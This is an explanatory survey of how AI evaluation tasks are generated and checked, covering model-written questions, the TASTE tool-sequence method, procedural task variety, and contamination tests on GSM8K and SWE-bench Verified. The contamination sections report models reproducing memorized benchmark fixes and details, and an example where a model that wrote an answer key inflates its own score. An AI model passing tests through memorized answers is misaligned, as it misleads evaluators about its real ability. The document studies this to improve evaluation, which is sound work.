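A model that writes questions from a document doesn't have to rely on memory. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) split each document into sections and had a model list topics in each section that would make difficult questions. The model then wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. The models being tested didn't see the document, so the model writing the questions could ask things that it couldn't have answered from memory itself.

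To compare these questions with human-written ones, the researchers took 100 samples from each of 12 existing datasets of questions that people had written about passages. A model lightly reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and added wrong options to those that had none. Thirteen models answered both the generated and the human-written questions. The table shows how closely their results on generated multiple-choice questions matched their results on human-written ones.

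| Question writer | Correlation of accuracy | Correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 |

The choice of question writer matters a lot, and a more capable model doesn't always write better questions. GPT-4.1's questions reproduced the human ranking less well than those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that its long, detailed questions gave away too much. But the generated CondaQA questions were shorter than the human ones and still easier, so shortening questions doesn't always solve the problem.

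The 13 models range from very small to large commercial ones, so almost any reasonable test would put most of them in roughly the right order. This makes the correlation of 0.91 less impressive. For open-ended questions, the correlation of rankings for the five combined models was only 0.61.

People and models wrote from the same passages in this comparison, so it shows how well models can write from a document, but not whether documents are a good source. A second experiment comes closer to testing that. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, write questions from openly licensed textbooks in six subjects, and compared them with questions on the same subjects in MMLU-Pro, a difficult human-curated exam. Models' accuracy on the two sets had a correlation of 0.78, and their rankings 0.83, although nobody had matched the topics. Questions from a suitable textbook can therefore rank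 models of very different strength much as an existing exam does.

Majurski and Matuszek also read 120 of the textbook questions. They found that 111 were well formed and had correct answers, and that the textbook fully supported both question and answer in 104. One of the bad questions asked about the protective films on the Statue of Liberty and on stainless steel "based on the descriptions provided", but the models taking the test had no descriptions. This fault is specific to questions written from documentation, because a writer with the page open can forget that the reader doesn't have it.

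The method is cheap. An average run with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model the researchers used, cost $16, including the evaluation. They don't yet recommend the method for testing the strongest models. It also tests knowledge of what a document says rather than the ability to do what it describes. A model may correctly answer a question about how a manual says to merge two spreadsheets and still fail to merge them.

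### How varied are a model's ideas?

Brainstormed questions aren't limited by a source passage, so their range depends on whoever is brainstorming. The best evidence comes from product design. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 ideas for student products from an MBA class in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. Potential customers rated the GPT-4 ideas higher on average, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas came from the model.

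However, the GPT-4 ideas were much more alike. The average similarity between two ideas, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4. When the model also saw six good ideas from earlier classes, the similarity of its ideas rose slightly, to 0.43. MineDojo's builders similarly showed GPT-3 a few creative tasks and asked for more. At least 80% of the gap between the students and GPT-4 remained after a model had reworded all the ideas, so most of it came from the content. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalyzed data from three other studies and found less variety in the AI-generated ideas in all three.

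No later model's ideas were as varied as the students', though several came close. Others, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which repeatedly suggested desk organizers, did worse. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models was about as varied as the students' ideas, which is another reason to use more than one generator.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, used a measure closer to coverage. They asked for ideas for fitness products and sorted each idea by the area of fitness, the need it meets and the form it takes, which gives 810 possible combinations. With ten ideas each, 99 people covered 208 combinations and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions covered 89.

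The team then gave each session a different persona, drawn at random from a large collection. One was a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. These sessions also covered 208 combinations. In another version, the model wrote short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then wrote out the ideas. With both this procedure and personas, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. People who followed a similar procedure did not produce more varied ideas.

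Personas may not work as well for every kind of idea. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) found that metaphors from simulated people were less varied than those from every human group it tested. The models came close to human variety only when their writing became less fluent.

Deng and colleagues also found that one person's ideas are no more varied than those from one GPT-4o session. Over ten ideas, people and GPT-4o both added about one new category per idea. The human advantage came from having 99 people who started from different ideas. A benchmark team may have only a few task writers, often from the same laboratory, as in OSWorld 2.0. Such a team could lose much of the advantage people had in these experiments, which recruited students and members of the public rather than small groups of experts.

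Newer models don't necessarily produce more varied ideas. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the first ideas from ten sessions covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for ten people. Personas still increased the variety. A builder who asks a current model for tasks in a hundred separate chats may therefore get many versions of the same few ideas, but starting each chat with a different occupation or situation can reduce the repetition.

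These results apply only partly to benchmark tasks, which, unlike product ideas, need input files, a scoring check and confirmation that they can be done. Unusual ideas may also fail more often. In the student experiment, the human ideas least like GPT-4's appealed less to customers. Builders should therefore measure variety after removing invalid tasks.

### When model-written tasks are good enough

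How well generated tests rank systems depends mostly on how close the systems are in strength. Generated tests can rank systems of very different strength even if some questions are wrong and most are a little too easy. In the translation study, the tests written by the three leading models all put three weaker open models in the same order, although GPT-4.1's test was biased toward one of them. The same tests gave three different winners when used to rank the leading models themselves.

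A small share of wrong answers in a test's answer key can distort a comparison between closely matched models. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, but one of them wrote the answer key and made seven mistakes in it. In the worst case, that model repeats all seven mistakes and scores 97, while the other answers those seven questions correctly and scores 83, so a tie becomes a gap of 14 points. For such a comparison, the answers would have to come from people, a program or several models, and none of the models being compared should have written the test alone.

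The tasks would also have to be hard enough that the best systems still fail some of them for reasons other than errors in the reference answers. If 7.5% of those answers are wrong, as in the textbook questions, a perfect system would score about 92.5%, and small differences near that level would mean little. Writing tasks from a document helps make them hard because the writer has information that the tested systems lack. But if the facts are merely obscure, the questions test memory more than reasoning.

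Gill and colleagues suggest using generated questions as large sets of cheap, simple checks, and people for complex cases and for judging how well a model works in real use. That seems right for a company checking whether an update has broken something, because the same flaws in the test affect both the old and new versions of its system. Generated questions are much weaker evidence of how much of a profession's work an AI system can do, because a model left to choose the tasks will probably return to familiar ones.

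Agent tasks are harder for a model to write than any of the tasks in these experiments, because the model also has to get the starting state and the scoring check right. OSWorld 2.0's builders had little success with models' proposals. Whatever the task, someone has to check a reasonably large random sample. To be 95% sure that fewer than one task in 20 is faulty, a builder would have to check 59 and find no faults.

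## Experiments on tasks generated from an environment's own data

Builders can help a language model write valid agent tasks by starting from what the environment contains, such as the tools of a simulated help desk. A solution to a task is then a sequence of tool calls.

### Scenario first or steps first

In scenario-first construction, the builder writes a story and then works out the steps it requires. If a customer wants to move a flight to Friday and add a bag, the agent has to look up the booking, search for Friday flights, change the flight and update the baggage. In sequence-first construction, the builder picks those four steps first and then invents a customer whose request requires them.

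Starting with the steps makes it more likely that a solution exists. *ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a scenario-first method, in which a model wrote a request and an agent searched for tool calls that would satisfy it. The scenario-first method worked 63.8% of the time. ToolGrad's method, which builds a working chain of calls and then writes a matching request, worked 99.8% of the time and gave longer solutions, with an average of 3.4 tool uses instead of 2.1. Its success rate is high partly because the calls had already run successfully before the request was written. The rate doesn't show that anyone would make such a request, and the tasks were meant to train models, not to test them.

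A scenario gives the steps a common purpose, but a builder can lose that purpose by moving to the technical details too quickly. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks, therefore expands each scenario into a full description of the user's work before creating the task files.

The main experiment with sequence-first benchmark tasks is TASTE, the method of Keren and colleagues. They used it to extend τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks, and they describe scenario-first writing as the standard approach it replaces. The telecom tasks, however, were already generated by a program, so in that domain TASTE is compared with another generator. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, started with 15 groups of small problems, such as the customer's phone being in airplane mode. Each problem has a way to cause it, a fix and a check.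 The program combined the problems into 2,285 tasks, each with at most one problem from each group, and the builders kept 114.

### How TASTE samples tool sequences

TASTE first learns which tools can sensibly follow one another. Its model chooses each tool by looking at the previous two. It keeps a table of counts, *C*⁺, for three-tool runs from plausible sequences, and another, *C*⁻, for runs from implausible ones. If *c* is the last two tools and *t* is a candidate for the next one, the model calculates a score from each table:

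S±(t | c) = (C±(c, t) + λ₀) / (C±(c) + λ₀ × number of tools)

Here *C*±(*c*) is the total count for all tools that followed *c*. The constant λ₀, set to 0.1, keeps the score of an untried tool above zero. The chance of choosing *t* is then proportional to:

(S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ)^T

The experiments set λ, the weight of the negative evidence, to 1. The exponent *T* falls from 3 to about 1.3 during training, so the choices become less concentrated on the best-scoring tools.

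Suppose the last two calls looked up a booking and canceled it, and both tables have the same total for this pair of calls. If "send refund" came next four times in plausible sequences and never in implausible ones, its ratio is 4.1/0.1, or 41. If "change flight" came next four times in implausible sequences and never in plausible ones, its ratio is 0.1/4.1, or about 0.02, so the model almost never changes a flight it has just canceled. A tool that neither table records after this pair has a ratio of 1, so the model still tries it occasionally.

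Training starts with the sequences from the existing tasks and continues for 3,000 attempts. Gemini-3-Flash judges whether each new sequence could solve a realistic request and identifies the faulty steps in those it rejects. These judgments update the two tables.

When tools were picked at random, 6.7% of the Airline sequences were plausible. Using counts from the existing tasks raised the figure to 16.7%, and full training raised it to 86.7%. All three percentages are multiples of 1/30, so each may be based on as few as 30 sequences. A language model judged which sequences were plausible, and the sampler had been trained on that kind of judgment.

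### From a sequence to a difficult task

For each domain, the trained model produces 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls. TASTE sorts them into as many clusters as the original benchmark has tasks: 50 for Airline and 114 each for Retail and Telecom. It then takes the medoid of each cluster, which is the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others.

The distance is a form of edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. In TASTE, swapping one flight search for another counts as 0.33 of an edit, swapping tools that do different jobs but both read data (or both change it) counts as 0.66, and any other edit counts as 1. Without these weights, the clusters mixed unrelated requests.

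Gemini-3-Flash then writes a customer's story around each medoid and creates the database records the story needs. Automatic checks confirm that the records exist and the planned calls run. Next, an agent tries to solve the task with partial hints, which list the planned calls out of order and with some details missing. The hints are partial because an agent could copy the solution from complete ones, and without any it might fail a valid task that was hard.

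Keren and colleagues tested this solver check on 136 original tasks, 17 of which were faulty according to a corrected version of the benchmark. Based on the reported rates, the check accepted about 80% of the valid tasks and two of the 17 faulty ones. Nearly all the accepted tasks were therefore valid, partly because most of the original tasks were valid. If half the original tasks had been faulty, about one in eight accepted tasks would be faulty at the same rates.

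The team also inspected the 15 finished tasks that no agent solved and found all of them valid. Inspecting only unsolved tasks can reveal impossible tasks, but not tasks that accept a wrong solution.

Finally, Gemini-3-Pro makes each task harder without changing the planned calls. In one base task, an airline customer gives the agent two reservation numbers and asks for one change at a time. In the hardened version, the customer withholds the numbers, has another booking to a nearby airport, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and demands compensation for three passengers. If the hardened version fails its checks, TASTE tries a milder one and keeps the base task if that fails too.

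Generating all 278 tasks cost $725, or about $2.50 per task plus $10 per domain for sampling and clustering. This is far less than the cost of the five hours of work that each task in the first OSWorld needed. However, TASTE started with a finished environment, including its tools, database and company rules.

### Three measures of variety

Keren and colleagues compare the old and new tasks using edit distance, type-token ratio and tool-frequency entropy. Take two invented sequences:

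- find customer → find booking → cancel booking → send refund
- find customer → find booking → change flight → add bag

Their edit distance is 2, because the last two calls differ. All the replaced calls change data but do different jobs, so the weighted distance is 2 × 0.66, or 1.32.

The type-token ratio is the number of different runs of consecutive tools divided by the total number of runs. Each sequence contains three runs of two tools, and only "find customer → find booking" appears in both, so there are five different runs out of six, a ratio of 0.83. Keren and colleagues average the ratio over runs of two to six tools.

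Tool-frequency entropy measures how evenly the tasks use the tools. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each tool's share of all calls. In the example, two tools each have a quarter of the calls and four each have an eighth, so the entropy is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.375, or 2.5 bits. If every call used the same tool, the entropy would be zero.

The table shows each measure for the original tasks and then for TASTE's.

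| Measure | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per task | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |
| Weighted edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Tool-frequency entropy (bits) | 2.60 → 3.50 | 3.23 → 3.38 | 3.86 → 4.34 |

The paper's largest gains, 124% in edit distance and 111% in type-token ratio, both come from the Airline domain, where the sequences also became four times as long. Longer sequences have more places to differ, and the edit distance is not adjusted for length. Edit distance divided by average sequence length fell in all three domains.

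The rise in the type-token ratio came mainly from longer runs of tools. For runs of two tools, the ratio rose only from 0.20 to 0.26 in Airline and fell slightly in Retail. But the number of different pairs in Airline rose from 20 to 133. The entropy figures imply that Airline has 14 tools and so 196 possible pairs, which means coverage rose from 10% to 68%. This increase is the clearest evidence that TASTE broadened the benchmark, though the new tasks also contain about five times as many pairs in total.

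Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 Airline sequences and compared them with 100 of the same lengths from TASTE's sampler, which were more varied on most measures. TASTE produced 68 distinct sequences and GPT-6 Luna produced 56. TASTE also had a much higher type-token ratio (0.84 against 0.49), but its edit distance was only slightly higher (3.51 against 3.34). GPT-6 Luna used the tools a little more evenly but repeated the same combinations more often.

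This favors TASTE, but by less than the comparison with the original benchmark does. Nobody checked whether the sequences in either set were plausible, and nobody turned them into tasks. A builder could also discard GPT-6 Luna's duplicates and ask it for more sequences.

### New sequences or harder customers?

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones. But the 0.28 is the share of Airline tasks it solved in all three of three attempts, a stricter standard than the single attempts behind the 0.61. On single attempts alone, its scores fell from 72–94% to 34–61%. These are the single-attempt results for four of the agents when Gemini-3-Flash also played the customer:

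| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |

These drops reflect both new tool sequences and deliberate hardening. To measure the effect of hardening alone, the team ran two agents on base and hardened versions of the same Airline and Retail tasks. Success rates were 36–55% lower on the versions hardened by Gemini. Gemini-3-Flash's total drops in those domains were 53% and 50%, so hardening could account for most or all of them.

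A smaller experiment on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, gave results in the same direction. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Agent | Original tasks | New base tasks | Same tasks, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

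The new sequences alone did not make AppWorld harder, and DeepSeek 3.1 did twice as well on them as on the original tasks. This may not be a fair test of the sequences, because TASTE gives base tasks in the customer-service domains clear, step-by-step instructions by design. If the AppWorld tasks are similar, that clarity could hide the difficulty of an unfamiliar sequence. The original sample also had only 24 tasks, and each agent ran once. To isolate the effect of coverage, the team would have to write ordinary customer requests around both old and new sequences, matched in length and detail.

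Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. On the hardened Airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scores 49% and Gemini-3-Flash 34% when Gemini-3-Flash plays the customer, but GPT-5.2 scores 34% and Gemini-3-Flash 56% when GPT-5.2 does. With 50 tasks, some of this could be chance, but a builder who used only one simulated customer would not have seen the ranking reverse.

Perhaps neither model behaves much like a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more alike than the people, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. TASTE's hardening counters some of this by instructing simulated customers to be difficult, but it may go too far. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users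 made agents' scores on τ-bench's retail tasks too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. Agents might therefore serve real customers better than their scores on the hardened tasks suggest.

### Plausible requests and common ones

Keren and colleagues want benchmark tasks to reflect common patterns of tool use, but their judge only checks whether a sequence could solve some realistic request. A model can make up a reason for almost any sequence. In one of the Retail base tasks, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, once because of "accidentally" closing the previous list. In the Airline example, the customer asks for every airport the company serves in between changing two reservations. Both requests are possible, but they are probably far less common at a help desk than simple cancellations.

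Clustering doesn't solve this problem, because a medoid is typical of the sequences the sampler produced, not necessarily of what customers request. Using the tools more evenly may also make the benchmark less realistic, since real requests probably need some tools more often than others.

A builder needs records of real use to find out what is common. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely generated tasks match such records, separately from validity and diversity. One of its measures compares how often each tool comes next. Suppose that after finding a booking, a company's agents cancel it 60% of the time and change it 40% of the time, while in the benchmark the shares are 20% and 80%. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

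Generated tasks can become less realistic as they become more diverse. Wang and colleagues hid words in existing task instructions and had a model fill the gaps. The more words they hid, the more diverse the tasks became and the less they resembled the originals. The "real" data in these experiments came from earlier benchmarks, so the method still needs a test on a company's own records. SynAE also divides edit distance by the length of the longer sequence. Doing the same in TASTE would have made its figures easier to interpret.

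Without such records, builders can at least require the steps to depend on one another. *ASTRA* (2026) has a model write tasks together with their tool chains, then recombines the chains and checks that the task or earlier calls can supply the information each tool needs. A pointless request for a list of airports could pass this check because it needs no information. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) is stricter because it picks connected paths from a graph of tool dependencies, so later calls have to use something from earlier ones. This should produce more coherent tasks, though a coherent task can still be rare.

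### Changing the object or changing the structure

In procedural generation, a program builds tasks from rules, usually with some random choices. The simplest kind is template generation, which changes only the item in a pattern such as "mine X". A program can also change the structure of the solution, as TASTE does when it samples new sequences.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change in Banyan, a grid world where agents gather objects and combine them by following a recipe. The agent sees the goal but not the recipe. The program can vary the map, the objects in the recipe, or the recipe's structure (its steps and how they depend on one another). Replacing the objects while keeping the structure is the closest equivalent to filling a template.

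The researchers trained agents on one set of tasks, switched them to unseen tasks of the same kind and measured how much their success rate dropped. This drop shrank toward zero as the first set included more maps, objects or structures. Simple substitution therefore helps agents cope with new objects. But only a greater variety of structures also led agents to improve on the first set while training on the second. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can reuse the same order of steps with new objects, whereas each new structure requires a different order.

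The study is about training small agents, not scoring them, but it fits the view that MCU's many "mine X" tasks test largely the same skill. The "craft X" tasks probably add more to the benchmark because their recipes differ.

Repeating an instruction can still be useful if the situation changes. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had a model build 64 simulated apps and generate 458,752 tasks in them. They trained 849 models on different selections of these tasks and tested them on other tasks, including AppWorld's. With 64 to 512 training tasks, taking them all from eight apps worked best. From 4,096 tasks on, using all 64 apps was clearly better. Above that size, giving each instruction four different starting databases also helped more than writing more instructions. "Buy a red mug" takes different steps in a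 shop with one red mug than in a shop with twenty, some of them sold out.

The team then compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps and 32,768 instructions, each with one database. The other had 64 apps and 8,192 instructions, each with four databases. Models trained on the second set did better on AppWorld, by 6.6 percentage points for the smallest model but only 0.3 for the largest. The second set's databases also had more irrelevant records, so the gain may not come entirely from the wider range of apps and starting states.

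## Contamination tests, source by source

Szot and colleagues could test their models on unseen tasks because they had chosen the training data themselves. Companies rarely publish what they train their models on, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in how the models behave.

A model's training data may contain a task, its answer, or the task's source material. For example, the Minecraft task "craft a clock" appears in a published task list, a recording of someone crafting a clock contains the answer, and the wiki page with the recipe is the source material. An agent may also find any of these during the test, on the web or in files left in the test environment.

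| Source of the task | What training data may contain | What an agent may find during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier benchmark | The tasks, any published answers and the original material | Copies of the questions and answer keys |
| Wiki or manual | The page, which may include the answer | The same page |
| Simulator data | Rules and recipes, through wikis and the game's own files | Files that the builders left in the environment |
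| Brainstorming | Similar ideas, but not the task until someone publishes it | Little until someone publishes it |
| Records of real work | The request, the discussion and the solution | Later records that show the solution |

Training on the exact test questions can raise a model's score. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models on test questions. The models improved notably on those questions and much less on new ones that extended them. Researchers outside the company can't control which questions a commercial model is trained on, so they rely on indirect tests.

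### Writing a fresh twin

One contamination test is to write a new version of an old benchmark, with different tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and give both versions to the same model. A model that has learned the skill should score about the same on both, while one that partly remembers the old tasks should do worse on the new ones.

Suppose a model answers 85% of 1,000 old questions correctly and 78% of 1,000 new ones, a gap of 7 points. The standard error of each score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.13 points for the old set and 1.31 for the new one. The standard error of the gap is √(1.13² + 1.31²), or 1.73 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 7 ± 3.4 points.

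Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the new questions may be harder. If a model that had seen neither set would score 85% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, difficulty accounts for 5 of the 7 points. New questions that are easier than the old ones hide contamination. Builders can compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to people, or to models trained before the old benchmark came out.

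Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did both. They built GSM1k, a new benchmark designed to match the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, since large numbers are harder for models.

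People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. The new set was therefore a good match for GSM8K, and perhaps slightly easier.

The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

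Memorized questions explain only part of these gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, a rough sign of whether the model had seen it, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained a separate model on model-written data to judge solution steps, then used those judgments to train Math-Shepherd. Zhang and colleagues suspect this process leaked GSM8K's reasoning without its questions. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

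A contamination test can also keep the old questions and change the numbers, which takes less work than writing new questions. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GSM8K and counted reasoning errors. The small model Gemma 2 2B did 6% worse on the altered questions and GPT-4o about 1% worse, while Llama 3.2 3B did 2% better. Contamination can't explain better results on altered questions, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence either way.

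Changing a condition so that the familiar answer becomes wrong has a much larger effect. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports losses of more than 50% on simple school problems in Chinese. These classic problems appear in many places, so the result is better evidence that models repeat familiar answers than that any particular benchmark leaked.

### Comparing tasks by date

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so it can't contain tasks created later. Researchers can therefore test for contamination by comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after the cutoff. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that keeps collecting new problems from three programming websites for this purpose. Each batch is only useful for a while, because the problems may enter the training data of later models.

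SWE-bench Verified is drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues whose builders used dates to argue that contamination was limited. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) quotes their claim that "difficulty does not correlate with issue resolution date". Later evidence is less reassuring, but it also shows that comparing dates can easily mislead.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of 110 similar tasks from after its release. Contamination may not explain all of the 29.5-point gap, because the two sets contain different bugs and the newer ones may be much harder.

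Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, instead sorted the tasks within each benchmark by whether a model had probably seen them in training. They first checked whether the model could complete distinctive lines from a project's code, which suggests that its training data included the project. They then checked whether the human fix was still in the project's code just before the training cutoff. If so, the model had probably seen the fix. On three open models with known training data, this method separated seen tasks from unseen ones well.

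For the leading system on SWE-bench Verified, 174 of the 500 tasks remained after this filtering. The system solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks and 74.7% of the remaining 174, a relative drop of 5.2%. Among the best results for each model, the drop shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models depend less on having seen the fix.

They also report drops of more than 20% for all ten top systems on bugs that take a person one to four hours. That comparison is fragile because filtering reduced these bugs from 42 to 25 or fewer. The leading system solved 19 of the original 42 and 9 of the remaining 25, so three more successes would have removed its drop. The ten systems also attempted the same bugs, so their results are not independent.

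### Asking for details from memory

Researchers can also ask a model for something that it shouldn't be able to work out. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models the text of a GitHub issue and the name of the project, but none of the code, and asked which file needed to change. According to the paper's chart, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for these shares of the tasks:

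| Tasks | Correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% |
| Newer tasks from the same projects | 59% |
| Tasks from seven other popular projects | 55% |

The text gives slightly different figures for the last two groups, but the order is the same. Some issues mention the file, but the gap remained when the team removed those issues. A correct answer alone doesn't prove that a model has memorized the task, because a programmer who knows a project well can often guess the file. The comparison between groups is better evidence. If o3's accuracy came only from familiarity with the projects, it should have been about as high on their newer tasks, unless newer bugs tend to be in less obvious places.

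Liang and colleagues also showed models the lines just before a fix and asked them to continue. Depending on the model, the output exactly matched at least one changed passage of the official fix in 11.7% to 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude 4 Opus had the highest share. Short passages may match by luck, so the share of memorized tasks is probably lower.

Builders sometimes check the solutions themselves for copying. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark made from public bug reports in distributed systems, compared 204 successful fixes with the official ones. Forty-four shared no line with the official fix, and none of the 155 analyzed in detail was identical to it. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but the paper acknowledges that a model could remember the idea behind a fix and write the code differently.

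### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues tested whether familiarity affects scores by disguising SWE-bench Verified. They reworded each issue, renamed files and functions throughout the project, reordered parts of the code, and rewrote code near the bug so that it did the same thing in another way. The bug stayed the same, and the original tests still decided whether a fix worked. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

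| Model | Original | Only issue reworded | Only names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak.

Rewording the issue made little difference, while changing the names lowered scores by 6 to 7 points. The models' performance therefore seems to depend more on prior exposure to the project's code than on prior exposure to the text of the task. In one case, an agent took 37 actions to fix a bug in Django, a popular web framework, and 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised version.

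Artificial names might also make code harder to understand, even for a model that has never seen it. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. It needed 8% more actions on the disguised versions, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. This supports their explanation, although a difference of a few points in the solve rate would be hard to detect with so few tasks.

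### How OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair SWE-bench, in which some tasks had unclear instructions or tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced the "human-validated subset" in August 2024. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The benchmark became a standard part of new model announcements.

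In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

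The first sign of contamination came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tests make memorized details like this more useful, because a model that only reasons correctly from the instructions will fail.

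OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models produced details that would be nearly impossible to guess. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced parts of the description and the fix, including a new rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the central lines of a fix from a short hint.

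OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models remembered, or how many points this added to their scores. Work by Chen and Wu and their colleagues suggests the effect is modest for recent models, perhaps 4 to 14 points, though they used different models and methods. Even a few points matter when the best systems' scores are so close. Since many of the unsolved tasks were also faulty, OpenAI had good reason to stop using the benchmark to compare leading models.

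According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its main scores. This keeps the benchmarks in use, but scores are harder to compare if each company removes different tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had described the benchmark as "contamination-resistant", with code that models had not yet seen. OpenAI questioned models about the benchmark and found fewer and milder cases of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

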